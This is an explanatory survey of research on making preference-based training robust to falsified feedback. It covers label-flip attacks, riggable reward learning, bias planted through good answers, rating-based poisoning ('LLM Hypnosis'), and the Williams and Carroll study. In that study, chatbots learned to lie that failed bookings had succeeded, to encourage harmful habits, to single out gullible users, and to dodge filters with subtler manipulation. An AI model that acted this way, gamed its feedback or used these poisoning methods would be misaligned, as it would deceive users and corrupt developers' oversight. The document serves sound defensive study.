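Extra exploration doesn't help either, because repeating a move only returns the stored estimate. In the proof, C flips can shift the estimated win rate by up to 4C/m. Without the raise, the same steps give 2C/m. The learner is safe because m is large enough that C flips have little effect on the estimate.

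### How strong was the attack on the grid?

Yang and colleagues tested R-P2R on their grid against an attacker who turned C wins into losses for every move other than down. The agent moved right in 24,429,701 of 25 million moves (97.72%), 104 fewer than with plain P2R and no attacker.

The published parameters show how weak this attacker was. They put m at about 8 trillion, as calculated earlier, and with a failure rate δ of 0.01 they give a flip budget of

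C = 8√d ln(4d/δ) / (ε₀α) ≈ 5.0 × 10⁶

Five million flips amount to about six in every ten million answers, and they lower the estimated gap between *right* and *down* from 0.6 to 0.599997. Pushing the estimate for *right* below the one for *down* takes flips in 14.6% of the answers about *right*, more than 200,000 times as many.

Plain P2R would almost certainly have survived this attack too. The flips shift each gap by about three millionths, and the squared errors over all 205 reachable combinations add up to roughly a thousandth of the threshold at which P2R would discard the true reward function. Yang and colleagues didn't run plain P2R against the limited attacker, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the learner survived because of the defence or because the attack was weak.

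A larger C wouldn't have made the test harder under the theorem, because m would have grown with it. The guarantee covers flips in at most a fraction αε₀/(32√d) of the answers, which is about 0.00006% on this grid. Even if the researcher accepted any policy within 3 points of the best, a standard so loose that always moving down would meet it, the guarantee would cover only about 19 flips per million answers.

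Asking more often therefore helps only against an attacker who can falsify a fixed number of answers. If the attacker controls one rater in a hundred, C grows in proportion to m, so the share of false answers stays at 1%.

In the grid, a defence that sees only win rates can't rank the moves better than plain averages do. If the attacker can flip 7.3% of the answers about each move, in either direction, it can lower right's win rate to 57.3% and raise down's to 57.3% in any square but the centre, and the learner can't tell which move is better. For right and up, whose win rates differ by only 2.3 percentage points, 1.2% is enough. Below these shares, the plain averages still put the better move ahead. Any improvement therefore has to come from other information, such as which rater gave each answer or what different moves have in common.

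A more informative version of the experiment would collect a few thousand answers per combination, increase the flipped share in steps from 0 to about 15%, and run both plain P2R and R-P2R at every step.

### Giving less weight to uncertain comparisons

A learner that gets only one answer per question cannot average out a false one. In the contextual dueling bandit that Di and colleagues study, the attacker sees the chosen pair and the true answer before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip at most C answers over all T rounds.

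A false answer does the most harm when the learner has made few comparisons. If it has compared "right" with "up" ten times and the two are about level, flipping one answer moves the win rate by ten percentage points and the estimated gap by about 0.4. After a thousand comparisons, one flip moves the gap by only about 0.004. An attacker who can falsify only a few answers therefore does the most harm by falsifying early ones, or ones about options the learner has rarely tried.

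Robust contextual dueling bandits (RCDB), the algorithm that Di and colleagues propose, reduces the weight of exactly those answers. Each option has d known features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights θ. In every round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It estimates θ by logistic regression (or the equivalent for another link function), in which each past answer counts according to its own weight w.
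2. It picks the pair of options with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus a bonus. The bonus is larger if the learner knows little about the difference between the two options.
3. It calculates the uncertainty of the chosen pair, u = √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z). Here z is the difference between the two options' features, and the matrix Σ records how much weighted evidence the learner already has in each direction.
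4. It gives the new answer the weight w = min(1, a/u), where a is a threshold fixed in advance.

The weight keeps w × u at or below a, so one flip can shift the estimate by at most a, measured relative to the learner's uncertainty, and C flips by at most aC. RCDB sets a = √d/(C√κ), where κ is the smallest slope of the link function (written α in P2R's guarantee). This limits the total shift to √(d/κ), about as large as the error caused by randomness in honest answers, so the learner's confidence region doesn't have to widen as C grows.

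Suppose a learner has a single unknown, the gap between right and up, and uses a standard penalty on large parameter values, with C at 45 and κ at 0.2. The first answer gets a weight of 0.05 and the thousandth a weight of 0.3. Answers count in full only after about 3,850 comparisons. An attacker who uses all 45 flips at the start corrupts answers that each count about a twentieth as much as one at full weight.

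RCDB weights each answer based only on the question. Unlike RIME's filter, it never labels an answer false, but it also gives less weight to honest answers to unfamiliar questions, which slows learning when nobody is attacking.

### What the flips cost, and why no learner can avoid it

Di and colleagues prove that, with high probability and apart from logarithmic factors, RCDB's regret is at most of the order of

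d√T/κ + dC/κ

The first term comes from the rounds in which answers have full weight, and it is the usual regret from learning from noisy comparisons. The second comes from the rounds with reduced weight. Here dC is added to d√T, whereas earlier bounds for similar problems with numerical rewards contained a term of order dC√T. With d = 5, C = 100 and T = 10,000, that earlier term is 50,000, while d√T + dC is 1,000.

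They also show that no algorithm can do better in general, using a problem with d options. One option is worth a quarter of a point and the others nothing, and the learner doesn't know which is which. The attacker replaces the answer with a coin toss in the first C comparisons that include the valuable option. Each round compares two options, so after dC/4 rounds at least half of the options have been in fewer than C comparisons. If the valuable option is among them, the learner has seen only coin tosses about it and has lost reward in almost every round.

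With five options and C = 1,000, this lasts for 1,250 rounds. By then, at least three of the options will have had fewer than 1,000 comparisons.

For the logistic link, the factor 1/κ in the first term is avoidable. κ is the slope of the logistic curve at the most lopsided comparison possible, but a learner that is doing well mostly compares good options with each other, where the curve is steep. A second algorithm, RCDB-S, replaces κ with an estimate of the slope at each comparison. Its leading term grows with √T but not with 1/κ. This can make a large difference if rewards vary widely, since κ shrinks exponentially as the largest reward gap grows.

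The factor remains in the term for the flips because the attacker can wait for lopsided comparisons. Turning one win in a hundred comparisons into a loss lowers the inferred gap by 0.19 if the option wins 95% of the time, but by only 0.04 if the two options are equal.

The bound is useful only when flips are rare. Suppose 5% of the answers are false however long training lasts. On one square of the grid, with a feature for each of the five moves and κ = 0.197, the term dC/κ comes to about 1.3 points of regret per round. The worst possible pair, down against down, has a regret of 1.2, so the bound guarantees nothing, even though the learner could cope easily if those 5% were random flips.

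### When nobody knows the budget

RCDB needs C to set its threshold, but nobody knows C outside a simulation. Di and colleagues suggest choosing a tolerance C̄ in advance and running the algorithm as if it were the true budget. If the attacker makes at most C̄ flips, regret is on the order of d√T/κ + dC̄/κ. If it makes more, the theorem gives no guarantee, and regret may grow in proportion to T.

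A tolerance of about √T adds little to the regret bound, because the second term is then no larger than the first. A higher tolerance unavoidably worsens regret when there is no attacker. Di and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Jiafan He and others that an algorithm that is nearly optimal without an attacker cannot keep its regret growing more slowly than T once the attacker has a budget of the order of √T or more. A method for adapting to an unknown C exists, but it works only if the attacker has to act before seeing which options the learner chose.

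The free tolerance becomes a smaller share of the answers as training gets longer. It is 45 flips in 2,000 rounds (2.2%) and 5,000 flips in 25 million rounds (0.02%). The attack on a dueling bandit in the previous section changed about 6,600 answers over 25 million rounds, so a learner that tolerates 5,000 flips has no guarantee against an attacker with that budget.

Late answers cause a similar problem, because the learner has less evidence and each false answer has more influence. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) uses one set of weights to limit the effect of both late and false answers. The regret is on the order of d(√T + C + D), where D is the average delay if delays are random and the square root of the total delay if an attacker chooses them. In the attacker's case, a total delay of a million rounds adds about as much regret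 as 1,000 flips. The algorithm doesn't require knowing which kind of delay is present, but its threshold still depends on the budgets for flips and delays.

### RCDB against four attacks

Di and colleagues simulated a problem with five features and 32 options for 2,000 rounds, with ten runs per setting. They used four attacks, each with a budget of 45 flips:

- **Greedy:** the attacker flips the first 45 answers.
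- **Random:** it flips each answer with a fixed probability until the budget runs out.
- **Adversarial:** it flips an answer only if the better option won.
- **Misleading:** it picks a poor option and makes it win every comparison until the budget runs out.

The adversarial attack flips every correct answer and leaves those that are already wrong unchanged, so at first the learner sees only wrong answers. This attack led to much higher regret than the greedy and random attacks.

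RCDB had lower regret than three existing algorithms under all four attacks. One of them, MaxPairUCB, chooses pairs by the same rule but gives every answer full weight, so the comparison isolates the effect of the weights. CoLSTIM came closest to RCDB under the greedy and random attacks but did worst under the misleading one. The researchers tuned the other algorithms' parameters for each attack and set RCDB's from C alone, which makes the result more convincing. When they raised the greedy attack's budget from 20 to 200 flips, RCDB's regret rose roughly linearly, as the theory predicts, and stayed below that of the others.

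These results are more informative than the theorem at this scale. Rewards in the simulation can range from −2 to 2, so κ is about 0.018. Even without its constants and logarithms, the theorem's bound is about 25,000, but a learner that chose the worst pair in every round would lose at most 16,000.

In the simulation, RCDB always knew the true budget, so the results don't show what happens if the attacker exceeds the tolerance. The reward was also an exact weighted sum of the known features, so the results don't show what happens if the features leave out something that matters. In that case, the learner might not be able to tell a false answer from a gap in the features.

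### Protecting the worst outcomes

Ni and Lai apply the same weights to tasks with several steps and one comparison per episode. Their algorithm, WSP-CVaR-RLHF, maximises the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of the total reward. CVaR is the average over the worst fraction s of outcomes, so it equals the ordinary average when s = 1.

Suppose one policy earns 1 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest, while another always earns 0.6. The first has the higher average, 0.9. But half of its worst 20% of episodes earn 0 and the other half earn 1, so its CVaR at s = 0.2 is 0.5. The second policy's CVaR is 0.6, so a cautious learner should prefer it.

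False answers can do more damage under this objective. If they lead the learner to value the bad outcome at 0.3, the first policy's estimated average rises by 0.03, but its estimated CVaR rises by 0.15, to 0.65, and the learner switches to the riskier policy. An error about rare bad outcomes can change CVaR by up to 1/s times as much as it changes the average.

The regret bound shows this amplification. Over K episodes, if the learner knows how the environment responds to its actions, the regret is of the order of

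(d/κ)√(K/s) + dC/(κs)

At s = 0.2, the first term is √5 (about 2.2) times as large as with ordinary averages, and the term for the flips is five times as large. The flips term grows more because an attacker can aim its flips at the outcomes that count most. The ordinary errors of learning grow less because the worst outcomes vary from one episode to the next, so the extra weight on them averages out to one over a long run. If the learner also has to discover how the environment works, the bound gains a third term, which doesn't depend on C because the attacker can falsify answers but not the learner's observations of its own trajectories.

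WSP-CVaR-RLHF plans as if the most favourable reward weights in its confidence set were true. The policy has to keep track of the reward collected so far, because under CVaR the best next action can depend on whether the episode is going badly. After the episode, the algorithm sets the comparison's weight before it receives the answer, so the attacker can't change that weight by flipping the answer.

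To test it, Ni and Lai built a two-step environment in which the learner chooses one of nine controllers and the environment then produces one of four outcomes. Some controllers are decoys that look attractive to a learner with overoptimistic estimates. The experiment ran for 6,000 episodes with s = 0.2 and 20 flips, with ten trials for each of four attacks based on those in the RCDB study.

The main comparison for WSP-CVaR-RLHF was a robust method that gives every answer full weight. Because all the flips could land where the learner knows nothing, the robust method widens its confidence set in proportion to C. With illustrative values (λ = B = 1 and κ = 0.197, where λ is the penalty on large reward weights and B bounds their size), 20 flips add 20 to the width of this set but only about 8 to the width of WSP-CVaR-RLHF's. With 80 flips, the increases are 80 and still about 8.

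| Average final regret over the four attacks | Weighted (WSP-CVaR-RLHF) | Unweighted robust method |
|---|---|---|
| Learner knows the environment | 2,603 to 2,700 | 5,367 to 5,505 |
| Learner has to learn the environment | 3,559 to 3,630 | 5,943 to 6,026 |

When the environment was known, the weighted method had lower regret in all ten trials under every attack. Both methods kept the true reward function in their confidence sets throughout. Having to learn the environment added about 890 to 980 to the weighted method's regret, much more than the difference between attacks.

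### An undefended learner that did better

Ni and Lai also ran a learner that assumes every answer is honest. It sometimes had lower regret than the robust methods even though its confidence set lost the true reward function. To see when the set failed, they varied the number of flips in the adversarial attack. With a known environment, the set kept the true reward function throughout in eight of ten trials at 60 flips and in none at 80. When the learner also had to learn the environment, the set kept it in eight trials at 40 flips and in none at 60 or more. The robust methods' sets kept it in every trial.

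The undefended learner did well because its confidence set was narrower, so it spent fewer episodes on controllers that only looked good under generous assumptions. The flips shifted its estimates enough that the set no longer contained the truth, but apparently not enough to make it settle on a bad controller. The 80 flips were 1.3% of the 6,000 answers. Spread evenly over comparisons of roughly equal options, they would shift an estimated gap by about 0.05, which would mislead a learner only if two controllers were almost tied.

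In this environment, then, regret mostly measures the price of caution. The experiment is good evidence that weighting is a cheaper form of caution than widening the confidence set for every possible flip. It is weak evidence that a learner facing this attack needs either. The three defences differ sharply in how hard their tests were:

| Defence | Largest number of flips | Share of answers | Undefended learner under the same attack |
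|---|---|---|---|
| R-P2R | about 5 million of 8 trillion for each comparison | 0.00006% | not run |
| RCDB | 200 of 2,000 | 10% | higher regret |
| WSP-CVaR-RLHF | 80 of 6,000 | 1.3% | sometimes lower regret |

The broken confidence set still matters because it leaves the undefended learner without its guarantee. In a task with two nearly tied controllers, that learner could rule out the better one and never return to it. Whether this happens depends on the environment. A researcher can build an environment that shows the failure by making two controllers closer in performance until the undefended learner picks the wrong one. The researcher can then check whether the defended learner still picks the right one.

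The robust methods may also be more cautious than necessary. Ni and Lai used the widths from their theorems without scaling them down, and a narrower set might still have contained the true reward function with less caution. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose a smaller width using separate test runs, but this is harder with an attacker because a width that is safe against one attack may fail against another.

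The clearest test of how much the defence itself hurts performance would be a run in which the learner prepares for 20 or 45 flips and nobody flips anything, but neither study reports one. Ni and Lai found that all three methods had the same regret without an attacker, but the robust methods in that test knew that C was zero.

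## When the learner's own outputs distort the feedback

The defences in the previous section limit the damage from answers that somebody changed. They can't help a learner that gets only honest answers but ends up with the wrong goal because its own behaviour determined which answers it got. Some agents can influence the answers they get by choosing whom to ask. A language model can do so through the responses it writes for raters to compare, and a chatbot through its conversations with the users who rate it.

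### An agent that chooses whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it. The running example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. A child who wants to be a banker can earn a reward of 10, while one who wants to be a doctor can earn only 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can earn the most by asking the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer, because choosing whom to ask already determined the goal.

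In their terms, a learning process gives each possible reward function a probability based on everything the agent did and saw. The agent expects to be judged by the average of these reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The process is riggable if the agent can change the expected value of this average by choosing a different policy, and unriggable otherwise.

A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, which means that the probabilities can be written as

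P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h is the history of what the agent did and saw, and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The agent's actions can reveal which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward function belongs to that environment. If the parents are certain to agree, the child's learning is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact.

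If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, since the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the answer depends on which one the child asks.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player whose colour depends on a coin toss and who is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the player can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. With or without the swap, the reward is equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. The player still swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

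With a riggable process, the agent may even accept a guaranteed loss. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career the child pursues, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available from asking the father. Yet asking the father would have been better for both a would-be banker and a would-be doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss.

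They also trained agents on a four-by-three grid. Money is one step north of the start and a stethoscope is one step south. The father is one step west and the mother is two steps east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent is scored by the average of the two reward functions. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct.

When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother, came back and took the money, for a reward of 9.5, although going straight to the money would have earned 9.9. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent asked neither and went for the money. This earned −0.1 under the correct reward function, but the agent estimated its value at 4.9 (half of 10, minus the cost of a step). Asking would have replaced that with a reward of less than 1.

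Armstrong and colleagues propose having the agent pursue the reward function it would have learned by following a fixed default policy, such as walking straight to the mother. With this change, the agent went straight to the money in one case and straight to the stethoscope in the other. But someone has to specify in advance both the default policy and what counts as an answer. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and the ability to correct the agent during training is one of the main reasons to use online RLHF.

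When the agents in these examples plan, they account for how their actions affect what they learn. In the usual form of online RLHF, the policy maximises only the current reward model, so training doesn't directly reward it for influencing future answers. But the learner's outputs can distort the feedback without any planning.

### Good answers that share a flaw

Alignment tampering is one such distortion. To demonstrate it, Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. For prompts containing the phrase "can you", they trained it to give accurate, safe answers that kept mentioning AI about as often as harmful or unhelpful answers that did not. After this training, 42.4% of the answers to prompts with the phrase contained the word "AI", compared with 11.8% of the answers to other prompts.

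The keyword is like the horn that sounded only when the agent on the grid moved right. Suppose a reward model adds *a* points for a good answer and *b* points for the keyword. If every winning answer is good and has the keyword, and every losing answer is bad and lacks it, the winner scores *a* + *b* points more than the loser in every pair. A model with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 then fits the data as well as one with *a* = 0 and *b* = 2. Pairs in which the worse answer has the keyword and the better one lacks it would distinguish the two models, but the language model rarely produced them. Hahm and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rank four answers to each of 5,120 prompts and paired the best with the worst. The keyword appeared only in the winner in 41.21% of the pairs and only in the loser in 0.12%, or about six pairs.

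When two answers had similar content, the reward model trained on these pairs gave the one that mentioned AI a higher score 76.9% of the time. GPT-4.1, whose rankings it had learned from, preferred the version without the keyword in 79.4% of such pairs. The reward model had learned the opposite of GPT-4.1's preference, even though the labels reflected that preference accurately. Human raters would have produced similar data. When 20 people chose the best and worst answers to 1,000 prompts, the keyword appeared only in the best answer in 36.05% of cases and only in the worst in 1.31%.

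Training on these comparisons raised the share of answers with the keyword from 0.19 to 1.00, whether it used direct preference optimisation or the reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The answers also got better, so a developer who measured only quality would be reassured.

The bias also grew under best-of-N selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Raising N from 1 to 16 increased the share of answers with the keyword from 0.20 to 0.60.

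Hahm and colleagues also trained a version that paired the keyword with quality on all prompts, whether or not they contained "can you". Its answers had the keyword 45.4% of the time with N = 1, 65.0% with N = 2 and 97.2% with N = 16. If the two answers are independent and one with the keyword always beats one without, N = 2 should give 1 − 0.546², or 70.2%. The observed 65.0% is close to this, so the reward model nearly always picked the answer with the keyword when only one of the two had it.

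This also happened with unbiased reward models. Hahm and colleagues tried four reward models that other teams had trained, all of which usually preferred the answer without the keyword when the content was similar. The share of answers with the keyword still rose with N, because the reward models correctly scored the better answers higher, and those answers mentioned AI. A developer who finds no bias in the reward model therefore can't conclude that training with it is safe.

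The tainted comparisons can also affect other models. PPO with a reward model trained on them raised the keyword rate from 10.0% to 21.4% in a clean model, Qwen3-4B, and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. Hahm and colleagues also mixed pairs in which only the winner contained the keyword into an ordinary dataset, at shares of 0%, 3% and 5%. At 5%, best-of-N selection increased the bias about as much as it had with the fully tainted dataset.

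The method worked for nine other biases, including sexist propaganda, promotion of brands such as Tesla, and arguments for the model's own continued operation.

Hahm and colleagues created the link between quality and bias themselves, and leave open whether it arises naturally in standard training. The quality gap in their main experiment was also extreme, because the prompt for the poor answers asked for harmful instructions without any warning. When they made the biased answers only slightly better, best-of-16 selection still tripled the keyword rate, from 11.0% to 33.2%, but the rate did not rise when the two kinds were about equally good.

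Something similar has happened by accident. OpenAI's *where the goblins came from* explains why some of its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. A reward signal for a playful "Nerdy" personality also favoured words for creatures, and the habit spread beyond that personality. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered such words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before it found the cause, and mentions of goblins became more frequent again. This reward signal favoured the words, whereas Hahm and colleagues' labeller disliked the keyword, so the case shows only that training can reinforce an irrelevant habit along with a rewarded style.

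### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to collect fresh feedback. Hahm and colleagues ran five rounds of iterated online RLHF, each time adding comparisons of the best model's answers to 2,560 new prompts and restarting from the original language model. The keyword spread as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth, though quality also improved more slowly in that round.

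The reward model never learned from the later comparisons that the keyword was unwanted. By then, the best model used it in nearly every answer, so most new pairs had it on both sides. Such pairs rose from 3.12% to 64.52% of the dataset, while pairs with the keyword only in the winner fell from 41.21% to 16.88%. The number of these winner-only pairs still rose, from about 2,110 to about 2,590, because the dataset had tripled. The number with the keyword only in the loser stayed at about six.

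Hahm and colleagues also tested three reward models designed to resist misleading patterns. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. InfoRM limits how much information about an answer the reward model can keep, so that it discards what doesn't help predict preferences. RRM adds artificial pairs in which an answer written for the prompt beats an answer taken from another prompt. The table shows the results with PPO. The win rate is against the original model, so 0.5 means no improvement.

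| Reward model | Highest keyword rate | Win rate reached |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 1.00 | above 0.9 |
| RRM | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| InfoRM | 0.59 | 0.64 |

RRM and InfoRM limited both the model's use of the keyword and its improvement. The experiment's design may explain much of this trade-off. The researchers had trained the model to put the keyword in its good answers, so discouraging the word left few good answers to reinforce. The trade-off might be smaller for a model that sometimes gave good answers without the keyword.

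Hahm and colleagues also looked for signs of tampering in the language model's internal representations, where its good and bad answers formed two separate clusters. Their test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampered model and two for an ordinary one. It was an unreliable way to find which prompts triggered the behaviour, because 56% of the prompts it flagged didn't contain the trigger phrase.

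### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

Chatbot users rarely compare two answers and more often give a single answer a thumbs up or thumbs down. Direct preference optimisation can't use these ratings because it needs pairs. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which can use them. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

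Let r be log(trained probability / starting probability) for an answer, and let z be the reference point. With the default settings, the method adjusts the language model to minimise

- 1 − σ(β(r − z)) for an answer that the user liked
- 1 − σ(β(z − r)) for an answer that the user disliked

where σ is the logistic curve and β sets how quickly the effect levels off. Training therefore pushes liked answers above the reference point and disliked ones below it. The reference point takes the place of the second answer in a comparison. It is an estimate of how far the whole model has drifted from its starting point, so the model can't succeed just by drifting further in every direction.

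Kahneman-Tversky optimisation also gives less weight than direct preference optimisation to ratings that strongly contradict the model. Suppose β is 0.1 and a user likes an answer for which r is 40 below z, so the current model strongly disfavours it. The logistic curve is nearly flat there, so the rating gets only about 7% of the maximum weight in the update. In direct preference optimisation, a comparison that contradicts the model by the same margin (a difference of −4 after multiplying by β) gets 98% of the maximum weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that ignoring such data helps when the label is wrong, but the model may then never learn things that are true but difficult.

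This protects the model from scattered errors that are implausible under the model, but much less from ratings that consistently reward a bad habit, because the habit becomes less surprising to the model with each round of training.

### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained for safety, and had it talk to simulated users. A second language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. In every round, the researchers labelled the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the chatbot on these with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, and then collected new conversations with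 the updated chatbot.

They built four kinds of situations:

- **Therapy talk:** a user wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling. The chatbot learned to encourage it.
- **Booking assistance:** a user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
- **Action advice:** a user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it.
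- **Political questions:** a user raises a political topic. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

These habits appeared within a few rounds, although the original model rarely showed most of them. Similar behaviour appeared in another model family, Gemma 2, at three sizes up to 27 billion parameters.

The ratings accurately reflected how satisfied the simulated users were. In the booking conversations, users were satisfied because they believed something false, much like the raters who thought the robotic hand was grasping the object. The action-advice conversations are closer to the riggable learning of Armstrong and colleagues. By design, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. Since a conversation's score averaged the ratings of all its replies, a message that changed the user's later behaviour earned more reward.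 The chatbot didn't need to plan this, because training reinforced whichever random variations scored well.

In the first experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy-talk environment more realistic by giving most users an independent character and honest standards. They made the rest gullible and had them reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else.

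Training on only the highest- and lowest-rated conversations can magnify a small group's influence. If the 2% of users who are gullible give the highest ratings, and conversations are selected from one pool across all users, they can supply up to 32% of the positive examples, because only 6.25% of conversations receive a thumbs up.

The chatbot could also target gullible users without being told they were gullible. In another version, with equal numbers of both kinds of users, the only difference was their favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to target those who liked red. When nothing in the opening message distinguished the two groups, it had to work out the user's type from the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of those with the others.

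### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety data into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. It improved the chatbot's scores on standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was.

The benchmarks were poor at detecting the problem. Chatbots trained on users who all rewarded harm often scored about the same as before training. Those trained with 2% gullible users scored no differently from the original model, because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour.

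The researchers also used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a simple instruction, a longer list of principles and a five-point scale for harm, and in a fourth version they used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked reliably. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the openly harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to produce them by training on the borderline ones that passed. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot instead learned the less obvious tactic of talking users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

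Williams and colleagues acknowledge that these situations are partly unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and users who take harmful advice always have a good experience. A real traveller would eventually discover there was no ticket and might complain. The researchers argue that the result matters as long as a few real users rate such behaviour highly, whether through weakness or to corrupt the model deliberately. The 2% result supports this, but the simulated minority rewarded harm far more consistently than real people probably would.

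They also expect ordinary annotators to be harder to exploit. A model that doesn't know who will judge its answer can only use tricks that work on the average annotator, whereas a chatbot learns about its users during the conversation.

### Evidence from real training

User ratings were among the changes in the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. The software developer Willison (2025) highlighted the part of OpenAI's explanation that said the changes together weakened the influence of the main reward signal, so the ratings may have done harm partly by diluting a better signal. OpenAI responded by giving much more weight to long-term user satisfaction.

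Later studies suggest that ratings are only one source of flattery. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured flattery after each stage of training in three open language models, using three benchmarks. After training on example answers but before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But these models learned from preference comparisons that developers had collected, not from the ratings of users they were talking to, so the study doesn't test the loop that Williams and colleagues built.

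*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined preference comparisons to see whether people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less, was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in a third. Much of this preference for agreement was harmless, because the user was right. For false claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries. People who judge answers to their own questions may thus be more inclined to reward undeserved agreement, as Williams and colleagues assumed, but the two datasets also differ in other ways.

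Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that a chatbot can adapt to its user without learning from that user's ratings. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. A study of user ratings should therefore test the chatbot with the same profiles before training, because some of the difference in how it treats gullible users may already exist.

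## Repeating the test on language models

Moving the experiment from the grid to a language model changes six things at once, and they push in different directions.

| What changes | On the grid | With a language model | Likely effect on vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of comparisons | About 8 trillion for each move in each square | Usually one for each pair of responses | Higher, because honest answers can't outvote a false one |
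| Reach of one answer | A single stored estimate | The scores of similar prompts and responses | Unclear, because false answers spread further and so do honest ones |
| Drifting from the starting model | Free | Costly, because of the penalty in training | Lower for behaviour that the starting model rarely shows |
| The attacker | Intercepts every answer and knows the true reward of the reference | Usually controls only its own ratings or some of the labels | Lower, unless few other people rate the same subject |
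| Updates | The policy can change after every episode | Developers retrain in batches | Lower, because a false answer can't affect later comparisons until the next batch, and developers can test the model first |
| The true reward | One table, which the researcher wrote | No table, and raters often disagree | Higher, because false answers look like differences of taste |

On the grid, the agent takes the move with the highest estimate, so a false lead of 0.2 made it settle on moving down. A language model trained with the drift penalty does best by multiplying the starting probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives a certain response 0.1% of the time, and an attacker makes it look 0.2 better than every alternative. With β = 0.1, training raises its probability only to about 0.7%. The same false lead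 would raise a response that starts at 30% to 76%. If the attacker fakes a lead of 2, even the rare response becomes almost certain.

Language models also explore less. The learner on the grid assumes the best about every move it hasn't tried, so it soon discovers the false reward for moving down. Reinforcement learning on a language model scores only the responses that the model writes, so a reward model that overrates a behaviour has no effect if the language model never produces it.

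### One user with a rating button

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who, like an ordinary chatbot user, can only write prompts and rate the replies. The attacker can't write training examples, because every reply comes from the model, so they phrase requests to make the model give a true statement about half the time and a false one the rest of the time. They then like the false replies and dislike the true ones. The model has to give both, because the attacker can't like a false statement that never appears, and the ratings would barely change a model that always gave it. The developer later trains the model on these ratings along with everyone else's, and the preference for the false statement carries over to ordinary questions on the subject.

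In the main test, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 2,000 rated replies. Of these, 200 were the attacker's and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. The training method was Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from single ratings. Before training, the model picked a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of two-option questions. After training, it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker had also included the ordinary question in each request. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 60%.

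With false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Adding ordinary feedback did little to prevent this. When the researchers mixed 100 false examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still picked the false headline 73% of the time. They conclude that the number of false examples matters more than their share of the data.

However, the ordinary feedback didn't cover the invented animal, so the attacker supplied 10% of the whole dataset but all of the feedback on that question. Similarly, in the grid, honest answers about moving right in one corner don't correct false answers about moving right in another, however many there are. The result therefore applies best to subjects that few users ask about. A useful follow-up would add more and more honest ratings on the attacker's question until the false claim disappeared.

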